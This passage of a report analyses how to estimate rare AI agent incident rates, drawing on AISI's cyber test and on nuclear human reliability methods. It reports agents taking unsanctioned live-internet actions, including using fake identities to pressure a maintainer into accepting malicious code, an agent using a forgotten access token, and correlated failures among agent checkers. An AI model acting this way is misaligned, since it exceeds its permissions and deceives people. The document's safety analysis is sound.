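AISI also produced one of the clearest examples of failures that are not independent. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cyber security challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, so these were near misses under this report's definition.

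The 19 actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) files the whole affair as a single incident. Counts of 1, 10 and 19 are therefore all accurate, depending on the unit. For a rate, the best unit is the run, because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing happened. The rate is 10 / 122 = 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, but this is not the chance that a run goes wrong, because some runs had several actions.

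Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. If Mythos 5 had made 109 of the 122 runs, this is the split we would expect from two equally risky models. The comparison therefore needs the number of runs for each model. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
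|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts, files and instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent and the first two models equally risky, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time. But if most of the nine runs resulted from one agent's efforts, they may amount to only two or three independent events, and the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The intervals in the table are too narrow for the same reason.

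The task also differed between runs. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely it is in other contexts. The 8.2% figure describes only these runs under these conditions.

### Too many features for too few incidents

With so few events, the simplest mistake in a regression is to include too many features. An old rule of thumb, which many people trace to simulations by Peduzzi and colleagues (1996), allows one feature for every ten events. The company's 60,000 runs had 16 incidents, so by this rule it could study one feature.

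Later research has undermined the rule. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis* (Van Smeden and colleagues, 2016) found that the evidence for it was weak. Earlier simulations had reached different answers partly because they handled a few extreme data sets differently. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed number with a calculation of how much data the model needs to estimate the overall risk precisely and to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

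This calculation is for prediction models. Estimating the effect of one feature requires a precise rate ratio, which usually takes far more than ten events. Detecting a reduction of a third takes 196 incidents according to the power calculation, even with a single predictor.

Testing many features also produces false findings. If an analyst tests 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and require a p-value below 0.0025, but detecting a halving of the incident rate then takes about 134 incidents instead of 71. The analyst needs fewer incidents if they decide in advance which one or two features matter most and test only those.

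Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. King and Zeng (2001) showed this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* and proposed a correction. In the simplest case, the estimated log odds for a group with k incidents are too low by about 1 / (2k) on average. This makes the odds about 12% too low for a group with 4 incidents and 4% too low for one with 12. Correcting both groups moves the company's ratio for approval from 0.67 to 0.72. The correction is easy to apply, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.1, so the bias is small compared with the uncertainty due to chance.

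### When one group has no incidents

Suppose the company had 12 incidents in 40,000 runs without approval and none in 20,000 runs with it. The rate ratio is zero, and the usual formula for its confidence interval fails because it divides by the number of incidents in each group. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that it is unreasonable to conclude from such a result that the sample was too small, as researchers often do. If approval made no difference, the chance of all 12 incidents occurring in runs without it would be (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, so the result is strong evidence of an association.

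A regression has the same difficulty. The model fits better as the coefficient for approval becomes more negative, so the best estimate is minus infinity. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, or complete separation if the features perfectly distinguish runs with an incident from runs without one. Both kinds become more likely as the analyst adds features. In practice, the software stops at some large negative number and reports a very large standard error, and a careless reader may conclude that approval has no significant effect.

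The usual remedy is a penalty that David Firth proposed in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (1993). A regression normally picks the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. Firth's method adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. This term becomes very negative as a coefficient approaches infinity. The penalty also removes most of the bias that King and Zeng described.

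With a single yes/no feature, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a run to each of the four groups: runs with and without approval, each with and without an incident. The company's estimate becomes

(0.5 / 20,000.5) / (12.5 / 40,000.5) = 0.08

However, the estimate now depends heavily on an added half incident that never happened. If the analyst had added a tenth of a run instead, the estimate would be 0.02. The upper end of the 95% interval is more informative, and is about 0.6 when calculated from the penalized likelihood. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an upper end of 1.35, so the interval includes 1 and the effect is hidden. The penalized model also predicts 13 incidents in these 60,000 runs, but there were 12, so an analyst who wants to predict incident rates should correct the intercept afterwards.

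### What a prior does to an estimate

Bayesian methods are a more flexible remedy. Before seeing the data, the analyst states a prior, which is a range of plausible values, and then combines it with the data. For the company's ratio, estimated at 0.67 from 16 incidents, a sceptical analyst might centre the prior on 1, meaning approval makes no difference, with a 95% chance that the ratio is between 1/3 and 3. A hopeful analyst might centre an equally wide prior on 0.5, because reviewers can refuse destructive commands.

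| | 16 incidents | 160 incidents, same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sceptical prior | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Hopeful prior | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The choice of prior matters about as much as the data when there are 16 incidents and hardly matters when there are 160. Neither analyst is being dishonest, but a company that reports only 0.57 should explain how it got that number.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different "noninformative" priors, which analysts sometimes use to avoid the choice, can lead to conflicting advice when no events have occurred. After 3,000 runs without an incident, the average estimate is 0.33 incidents per 1,000 runs with a uniform prior and 0.17 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard option. The paper argues for using all the available information, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire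 when someone uses them in later decisions.

In partial pooling, the analyst estimates the prior from the groups themselves, so the estimate for a group with few runs also uses data from the other groups. The empirical Bayes correction for a bad quarter worked this way. If an analyst pooled the models in AISI's test using a prior worth 20 runs at the average of 8.2%, Mythos 5's share would fall from 21% to 17%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would rise from 3% to 5%. Pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes an unusually dangerous model look closer to average than it is. This is a serious drawback when the test is meant to find dangerous models.

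Luettgau and colleagues built their HiBayES framework around partial pooling, and say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Small samples are common because some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each, according to AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers. But the priors in Luettgau and colleagues' examples are for benchmark scores, with the average success rate centred on 50% and most of the probability between about 12% and 88%. If the company used such a prior for incidents, 3,000 runs without an incident would give an estimate of about 2 incidents per 1,000 runs, twice the upper limit from the rule of three. Running the checks that Luettgau and colleagues recommend before fitting a model should reveal this mistake.

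They also say that an analyst who estimates everything in one multilevel model doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but this claim needs qualification. Pooling reduces false findings by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, and the prior determines how strongly it pulls them. An analyst who tests 20 features with very wide priors gets little protection from false findings.

They also say that if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, the two models perform equally well. This is dangerous when events are rare. Suppose two agents each make 30 runs without an incident. With a uniform prior, both get the same interval, 0% to 9%, but one agent's incident rate could still be a hundred times the other's. To show that two designs are equally safe, the company should decide how large a difference it could tolerate and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

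### Intervals for small tests

The standard interval for a proportion is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred results. The standard error is zero when there are no failures, so the interval has no width and an agent with 20 clean runs appears perfectly safe. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

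Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 results, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Two easy replacements did well, the Wilson interval (the method behind the figures for AISI's test) and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 20 runs without an incident, both put the upper limit on the incident rate at about 16%. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters worked at every sample size.

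The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the main simulations because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same prior that their analysis used. When they drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones. But average performance across success rates from 0% to 100% is weak evidence of performance at incident rates of 1 in 1,000, where a uniform prior greatly overstates the risk unless there are thousands of runs.

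*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends running a test until the interval is as narrow as the analyst specified in advance, and declaring a difference only if two intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, the second rule amounts to requiring a p-value below about 0.006, which takes about two thirds more runs than the usual 5% level. The rule reduces false findings, but a company that treats overlapping intervals as proof of no difference will miss real differences.

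*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mostly uses non-Bayesian methods, although one of its recommendations favours Bayesian ones. According to the paper, this choice is less important than avoiding two common mistakes: reporting no uncertainty, and analysing a language model's raw verdicts as if they were correct. The second mistake is especially harmful when events are rare, as the false alarms in the company's logs showed.

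### Rates too low to test

Better confidence intervals cannot make up for too few test runs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, considered systems such as flight controls, where the acceptable failure rate may be one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

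Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. The almost 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study were enough to compare crashes, but human drivers would have only about half a death over that distance, so the miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

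Engineers often try to avoid this limit by combining safeguards. If an agent issues a destructive command in 1 run in 1,000 and a reviewing agent misses 1 in 1,000 destructive commands, the combined rate seems to be 1 in a million. This holds only if the reviewer catches this agent's destructive commands at least as reliably as others. If it misses 10% of them, perhaps because both agents are copies of one model, the rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several independently written versions of a program. Testing whether the versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much data as testing the whole system.

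Agents are easier to test than cars because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Showing that the incident rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million independent runs without an incident, which might cost $3 million at a dollar each. If the company had only 500 different tasks and ran each one 6,000 times, the runs would not be independent, and it would learn a lot about those tasks but little about others. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever a new model version made different mistakes.

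For the rarest and worst incidents, it may be easier to remove the agent's ability to cause them than to estimate their risk. If an agent has no route to the live database, the company doesn't need 3 million clean runs to show that the agent won't delete it. The company still has to check that no route exists, including through a forgotten access token like the one the PocketOS agent found.

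## Whether error estimates from human crews carry over to AI agents

A company whose new agent has had no incidents yet could try to use error rates from another field. Since at least the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated how often people make mistakes and how much poor conditions raise that rate. An agent's builder also controls some of those conditions, such as whether instructions are unclear or feedback is missing. If the human figures held for agents, the company could estimate the effect of a design choice without waiting years for enough incidents.

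The basic quantity in the field of human reliability analysis is the human error probability, which is the number of errors people make on a given task under given conditions, divided by the number of opportunities for error. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure or a poor procedure, that raises or lowers this probability.

### SPAR-H

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simple method called SPAR-H. The analyst starts with a base probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers any kind of thinking or deciding, or 0.001 for an action such as pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight factors and multiplies the base by a number for each one. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list a multiplier of 2 for high stress, 5 for a highly complex task and 10 for barely adequate time.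 A crew that faces all three while diagnosing a fault has an error probability of

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 1.0

This would mean that the crew always fails, and one more adverse factor would push the probability above 1. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give a correction for products that are too large. If F is the product of the multipliers, here 100, then

corrected probability = 0.01 × F / (0.01 × (F − 1) + 1) = 1 / 1.99 = 0.50

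The correction amounts to multiplying the odds instead of the probability, as logistic regression does. A probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, or about an even chance.

Whaley and colleagues describe the correction for cases where the product exceeds 1, but using it only in those cases can lower the estimate when the crew's situation gets worse. For example, high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and an incomplete procedure (20) give 0.80 without the correction. Adding poor work processes (2) would raise the product to 1.6, which the correction reduces to 0.62. Using the correction every time would avoid this.

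A more serious difficulty is that the factors overlap. A crew may be under stress because it has little time, and the task may seem complex for the same reason. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice. If the lack of time explains the other factors in the first example, the analyst should use only the multiplier of 10, and the estimate is 0.10 instead of 0.50. Careful analysts could disagree about which estimate is right.

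### Where the multipliers came from

Most of SPAR-H's multipliers come from an older handbook, the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP), published in 1983. In its tables, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 0.1 if a crew has 20 minutes and 0.01 if it has 30. This tenfold difference is the source of the multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time. The multiplier of 5 for a highly complex task comes from the difference between responding to six simultaneous alarms and to three. Where THERP had no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers took one from another method or relied on expert judgement. For example, they had no data to support the multipliers for good conditions.

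The multipliers have also changed a lot between versions. The 1995 version multiplied the error probability by 10 if a crew had no procedure, and the 2005 version multiplies it by 50. For diagnosis, the multiplier for a crew that works badly together fell from 10 to 2. The 1995 version combined complexity, stress and workload into a single factor, with a maximum multiplier of 5 unless the crew had too little time to succeed. It would have given the crew in the example an error probability of 0.05, a tenth of the 2005 figure.

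Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply and may not be independent. They recommend checking the results against a plant's own history and the opinions of people who know the work.

### From incident files to simulators

The NRC's first attempt to replace expert judgement with data recorded only failures, as the public catalogues of agent incidents do. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes how NRC researchers studied reports of nuclear events in which people performed badly. Each event took about a month, and they had covered about 20 when they stopped in 2011. The files explained in detail what had gone wrong, but nobody could calculate an error probability from them without also knowing how often crews did the same thing correctly.

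The NRC therefore turned to training simulators, where instructors see every success as well as every failure. In its SACADA database, instructors describe the conditions of each task before the exercise and rate each crew afterwards. Plants have used the software since 2012, partly because it also helps them train operators.

Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, analysed 25,784 performances of 2,014 different actions. For tasks in which operators worked the controls, they looked for conditions associated with unsatisfactory ratings. Two of these were that the operator could not undo a mistake and that something about the situation was non-standard. If the published counts for each condition include its combinations with others, as they appear to, subtraction gives these results:

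| Condition | Performances | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake can't be undone, standard situation | 576 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Mistake can be undone, non-standard situation | 178 | 0 |
| Mistake can't be undone, non-standard situation | 96 | 13 (13.5%) |

In the group that Azarm and colleagues label "other combinations", 0.7% of 1,970 performances were rated unsatisfactory. Neither condition alone was associated with a higher rate, but the two together were associated with a rate 19 times as high. A model that multiplied the two separate effects would have predicted no increase. One possible explanation is that crews made mistakes in all the non-standard situations but corrected them where they could, and the instructors then rated the performance as satisfactory.

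In the worst combination of conditions, 5 of 16 performances (31%) were unsatisfactory. The crews faced several demands at once, a non-standard situation and mistakes they couldn't undo. Adding barely adequate time to these conditions doesn't change the counts, so all 16 seem to have been short of time too. If the performances were independent, the 95% interval would be 14% to 56%. But the database averages about 13 performances per action, so the 16 may be different crews attempting only one or two exercises. In that case, the 31% may be due more to a badly designed exercise than to the conditions.

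Chang and Franklin point out that the effect of one factor can depend on the others, and that many combinations of factors have no data. They also expect analysts to adjust the simulator results before applying them to real events, because crews may then be under more stress and the standard for success may differ.

### Regressions on Korean crews

South Korea's nuclear research institute has fitted regressions to its simulator records, which it collects under a scheme called HuREX. *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016) used 223 training records from copies of real control rooms. It fitted a logistic regression for each type of error, and software chose the predictors from a list of 27.

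The most informative model concerns supervisors who forgot to tell an operator to adjust something, which happened in 52 of 845 opportunities (6.2%). The odds of forgetting were 21 times as high when the written procedure contained a negative or an "or", and 0.04 times as high when the scenario was part of the crew's current training. Operators omitted simple adjustments less often than supervisors omitted the instructions, in 1.8% of cases.

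The estimate of 21 is probably too high, because an automatic search through 27 candidates tends to pick predictors whose effects look larger by chance. The published table gives no confidence intervals. In another of the models, operators comparing a reading with a limit made 5 errors in 395 attempts, and the estimated odds ratio for having several faults at once was 1.5 billion. Estimates become this extreme when there are so few errors that a predictor separates them perfectly from the successes. The Korean researchers recognize the problem and interpret only models with at least eight errors.

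Steps that require the crew to keep watching for a condition while doing other work had 39 times the odds of a forgotten instruction but only 0.06 times the odds of a wrong one. Kim and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who forgets to give an instruction has no chance to give the wrong one. An analyst who had studied only wrong instructions would have concluded that such steps were safe.

### Automation and checking

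Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) used logistic regression to test whether automation makes operators more error-prone, in a report for the NRC titled *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. Licensed operators and students started up a simulated reactor, with some controls automated in some runs and manual in others. They report "regression coefficients" of 2.651 for all participants, 4.119 for students and 1.683 for licensed operators, and only the first two are statistically significant, at the 10% level. Park, Boring and Ulrich interpret 2.651 as the factor by which automation multiplies the probability of an error. If it were an ordinary logistic coefficient, automation would multiply the odds of an error by exp(2.651), or about 14. The correlation between automation and errors was only 0.066, so it is more plausible that 2.651 is itself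 the multiplier, though it probably applies to the odds of an error rather than the probability.

Park and colleagues noticed that many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic control was running. They suggest that expertise may prevent this, because the result for licensed operators was not significant. But the regressions don't test whether the two groups differ, and an estimate of 1.683 is hardly evidence of no effect.

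The unit of exposure could also explain some of the result. The regression compares errors per task, and starting the reactor manually involves more tasks. Suppose an operator makes one error per start-up with or without automation, but performs 10 tasks with it and 20 without it. The error rate per task is then twice as high with automation, although the number of errors is the same. The analysis of the company's agents had the same problem when approval looked helpful per run and harmful per tool call.

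Park and colleagues also found that crews in Korean digital control rooms corrected 65 of their 251 errors, or 26%, even though several people were in the room to notice them. One established method multiplies the error probability by 0.1 if operators review their own work and by 0.5 if there is an extra crew member. Together, these multipliers would leave only 5% of errors uncorrected, compared with the 74% that the crews left. Some of the errors may have been too minor to need correcting, but Park and colleagues conclude that the multipliers may need to change.

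### Predictions tested against crews

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports on the Halden study, which tested whether these methods can predict how well crews perform. Real crews faced simulated accidents at a research reactor project in Norway. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict the results, and an independent group compared the predictions with what the crews did. The second phase covered nine crew actions after a simulated steam generator tube rupture.

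The study found strengths and weaknesses in the methods, and concluded that they would be more reliable if analysts paid closer attention to what a crew would have to do. But it rarely had more than one team using the same method, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analysts caused a poor prediction. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise at an American plant with several teams for each method. Its findings largely agreed with Halden's, and it concluded that one of the main reasons results vary is that analysts used the methods inconsistently.

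Studies like these are much better at testing explanations than probability estimates. Suppose ten crews attempt an action and all succeed. The chance of this is 90% if the true error probability is 0.01 and 35% if it is 0.1, so the result can't rule out either figure.

### The argument for borrowing

The human estimates are uncertain even for the people they describe, but an uncertain estimate could still be better than none. Suppose the company finds that the instructions for its database agent are ambiguous. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 5 for a procedure that is available but poor, and the company would like to conclude that rewriting the instructions will remove four fifths of the agent's errors. To borrow human figures in this way, for a single agent or a team, it has to assume that:

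1. the same conditions cause errors in people and agents
2. people and agents have similar error rates under good conditions
3. the effects of several conditions combine in the same way
4. agents that check each other are as independent as members of a crew
5. the agent stays the same for long enough to use the estimate

The company doesn't need all five for every decision. For instance, it can rewrite the instructions because the first is plausible, without relying on the figure of 5.

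### Shared causes

The first assumption is the easiest to defend, because some conditions make a task harder for both people and agents. If a procedure says "do not delete the table unless it is a copy or the owner has left", both have to work out what the "or" applies to. If a tool reports success when it has failed, both will miss the failure. Both also lose information in handovers. The OpenClaw agent apparently lost its instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its history, much as a day shift might fail to tell the night shift about an open valve.

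Six of SPAR-H's eight factors have a plausible counterpart for agents:

| SPAR-H factor | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Available time | Limits on time, steps or the amount of text the model can take in |
| Stress | None obvious |
| Complexity | Number of steps, tools and systems involved |
| Experience and training | Model version, and examples or documentation in the prompt |
| Procedures | System prompt and task instructions |
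| Ergonomics | Names of tools and databases, error messages, format of results |
| Fitness for duty | None obvious |
| Work processes | Handovers, division of work, rules about who approves what |

There is some direct evidence that conditions matter, since agents in *Workerville* behaved unsafely much more often under adverse working conditions.

However, a counterpart may share a name with a human factor and work quite differently. A person who is short of time may rush and press the wrong button. An agent that reaches its step limit may simply stop, which would be an incident only if it left something half done. Agents don't get tired, so SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness has nothing to apply to. (An agent may do worse late in a long run, but if so, the likely reason is the accumulated text, and a new session would fix it.)

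Agents also fail for reasons that SPAR-H leaves out. Hidden text on a web page can redirect an agent. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change what the agent does, while an experienced operator would usually treat both wordings alike. A builder who tested only the conditions in SPAR-H would miss some of the most important ones.

### Base rates

The second assumption is much weaker. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, the rate of permanent data loss varied more than fivefold among six small models, so no single base rate could describe them all. There is also no reason to expect any of their rates to match SPAR-H's base rate of 0.01.

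Base rates don't carry over well even among human operators. Park and colleagues give error counts for "dynamic manipulation", which means controlling a changing process, such as cooling a reactor by adjusting valves. All the operators in this table were licensed:

| Simulator | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor, highly simplified, one operator | 43 | 15 | 35% |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator, more complex, one operator | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
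| Full-scope digital control room, whole crew | 556 | 29 | 5.2% |

The rate on the simplest simulator was about 45 times the rate on the next one. The tasks must have differed somewhat, and the operators may have been unfamiliar with Rancor, but both tasks were of the same general type in the same classification. A company would have no good reason to choose one of these three rates over the other two for an agent.

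The company can measure the agent's own error rate under good conditions and take only the multiplier from the human data, so it doesn't need a human base rate. If the agent makes 2 errors per 1,000 runs with clear instructions, a multiplier of 5 gives a predicted rate of 10 per 1,000 with ambiguous ones.

This is a sensible improvement, but a multiplier's effect also depends on the base rate. If an agent already fails 30% of the time, multiplying that rate by 5 would give an impossible 150%. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives a failure rate of 68%, which is only 2.3 times the original rate. Human multipliers mostly describe trained people who rarely make mistakes, while many tests of agents use tasks on which failure is common.

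### Combined effects

The third assumption is that the effects of several conditions combine the same way for agents as for people. This is hard to defend because researchers don't know how these effects combine for people. SPAR-H multiplies the effects, but in the SACADA data two conditions that looked harmless separately had a large effect together. The *Workerville* results for agents didn't fit simple multiplication either, though that evidence was weak.

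A company that only wants to know which problem to fix first may not need this assumption. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of error by 50 for a missing procedure and by 2 for high stress, and the order may be right for AI agents even if both figures are wrong. But the order could also be different. A model that has read thousands of database manuals may need a written procedure less than a new employee does, yet its error rate may depend heavily on whether two databases have similar names.

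A small test would be more informative than the human ranking. The company could give the agent the same tasks with clear or ambiguous instructions and distinct or similar database names, in all four combinations. If ambiguity and similar names each double the error rate, and both together raise it tenfold, the company can remove most of the risk by fixing either one.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

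Many designs for teams of agents rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two checkers review every destructive command, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is the share that each one misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this is

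0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6%

If two checkers each miss 5% of bad commands and their errors are independent, 25 out of 10,000 bad commands would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, about 260 would, because the second checker would catch less than half of what the first one misses instead of 95%.

Nuclear engineers allow for dependence between people who check each other's work. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and its formula for high dependence gives the same 2.6% in this example. Whaley and colleagues explain that dependence comes from a shared mindset. A crew that has misunderstood the situation is likely to get everything it does next wrong, until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A second checker is more likely to repeat the first person's error if the two know and trust each other and the check doesn't use a form.

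Dependence is probably stronger among agents than among human operators. Agents may be copies of one model with the same instructions, without the differences in memory and habit that operators have, so an ambiguous sentence that misleads one will often mislead all of them. Agents can also affect each other's behaviour directly. In AISI's cyber security test, later agents used files that an earlier one had left online.

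Using a different model as the checker should help if the two models make different mistakes, but a company shouldn't assume that they do. Two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text, and both models will be wrong if they rely on the same misleading tool output. A human reviewer is probably less similar to the agent than another model is, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of its next action can come away with the same misunderstanding.

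The human figures for dependence may not apply to AI agents, but the explanation behind them suggests giving the second checker information that the first one didn't have. For example, the second checker could query the database to see whether the table is live, instead of reading the first agent's claim that it is a test copy.

The company can also measure how strongly the two checkers' misses are related. It could plant 1,000 bad commands among ordinary ones and have both checkers review them all. If each misses 50, they would share two or three misses by chance. If they share 26, the correlation is about 0.5, and the company should estimate the chance that both miss a bad command at 2.6% rather than 0.25%. The planted commands need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, since checkers may agree on easy cases and differ on hard ones, or the reverse.

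### A new performer overnight

A plant's operators keep their training and most of their habits from one year to the next, so an estimate from last year's simulator sessions is usually still relevant. But human estimates can go out of date too, which is why the NRC wanted new figures for digital control rooms. In the Korean data, crews failed to correct 65% of information-gathering errors in older analogue rooms and 44% in digital ones. For errors in operating the controls, the shares were 55% and 87%. The numbers of errors were small, but analysts clearly could not have used the analogue figures for digital rooms.

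For an agent, a company can replace the performer itself overnight by switching to a new model. The new model may have a lower error rate, but it may also make different kinds of errors, and this can change the effect of every safeguard around it. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obviously wrong deletions and 20% of subtle ones, and they are equally good at this before and after the switch:

| Per 100,000 runs | Old model | New model |
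|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong deletions | 80 | 10 |
| Subtly wrong deletions | 20 | 20 |
| Deletions that get past the reviewers | 8 + 16 = 24 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| Rate ratio for approval | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The new model is safer, with or without approval. But approval now prevents only 43% of wrong deletions, down from 76%, because the new model no longer makes the mistakes that reviewers are good at catching. A company that applied the old ratio of 0.24 to the new model's 30 wrong deletions would expect about 7 to get through, but the actual number would be 17.

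There is evidence that results can fail to carry over between models. The equation in the agent-scaling study picked the wrong architecture for all three newer models, and the new model in the *AGENT-RISK* replay test reproduced none of the logged runs.

Some estimates should remain accurate better than others when the model changes. A scaffold that blocks every deletion in the live database works the same way with any model. The effect of an instruction in the system prompt depends entirely on how the model responds to it. Narrow permissions fall in between, because they remove some of what an agent can do, but a new model may be better at finding a way around them. The company should therefore retest its prompts after every change of model, but can retest its hard limits less often.

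### Using human estimates as starting points

Error estimates from human crews apply most directly to the people in the system. An approval step depends on a human reviewer, and nuclear engineers have spent decades studying how people monitor and check things. Whaley and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring for long periods and that their performance typically drops after about 30 minutes. The case of the students who stopped watching the core temperature is also a good reason to worry about reviewers who have other work to do while an agent runs.

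Even when people review an AI agent's commands, a company should take seriously the risk that they miss bad ones but should not adopt the published error rates. The estimated miss rate would be 1% using SPAR-H if the company treated a review as a diagnosis under good conditions, and about 74% using the Korean records if it treated a review as control-room checking. Neither situation is like that of a software engineer who has to approve 200 database commands in an afternoon.

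Human reliability analysis is a good source of hypotheses about AI agents. The Korean regressions suggest removing negatives and "or" from instructions, and checking whether an agent that gives instructions makes more mistakes than the agents that carry them out. The SACADA results suggest paying more attention to unusual tasks on which a mistake can't be undone. These ideas are easy to test because a company can run an agent thousands of times on variations of the same task, which a power plant can't do with its crews.

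A company that also wants to use the numbers can treat them as a wide prior. For ambiguous instructions, it might centre the prior for the rate ratio on SPAR-H's 5, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 50. This range allows for a much larger effect than in people, or for no effect. Suppose the company then finds 20 wrong deletions in 1,000 runs with clear instructions and 50 in 1,000 runs with ambiguous ones. The ratio in the data is 2.5, and combining it with the prior gives 2.6. If the company had made only 100 runs of each kind and found 2 and 5 wrong deletions, the estimate would be 3.2.

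The estimate depends heavily on the width of the prior. If the company had trusted SPAR-H enough to use a range of 4 to 6.25, the larger test would have given an estimate of 4.5. A figure originally based on a judgement about control room procedures would then have influenced the estimate more than 2,000 runs of the agent the company was about to deploy.
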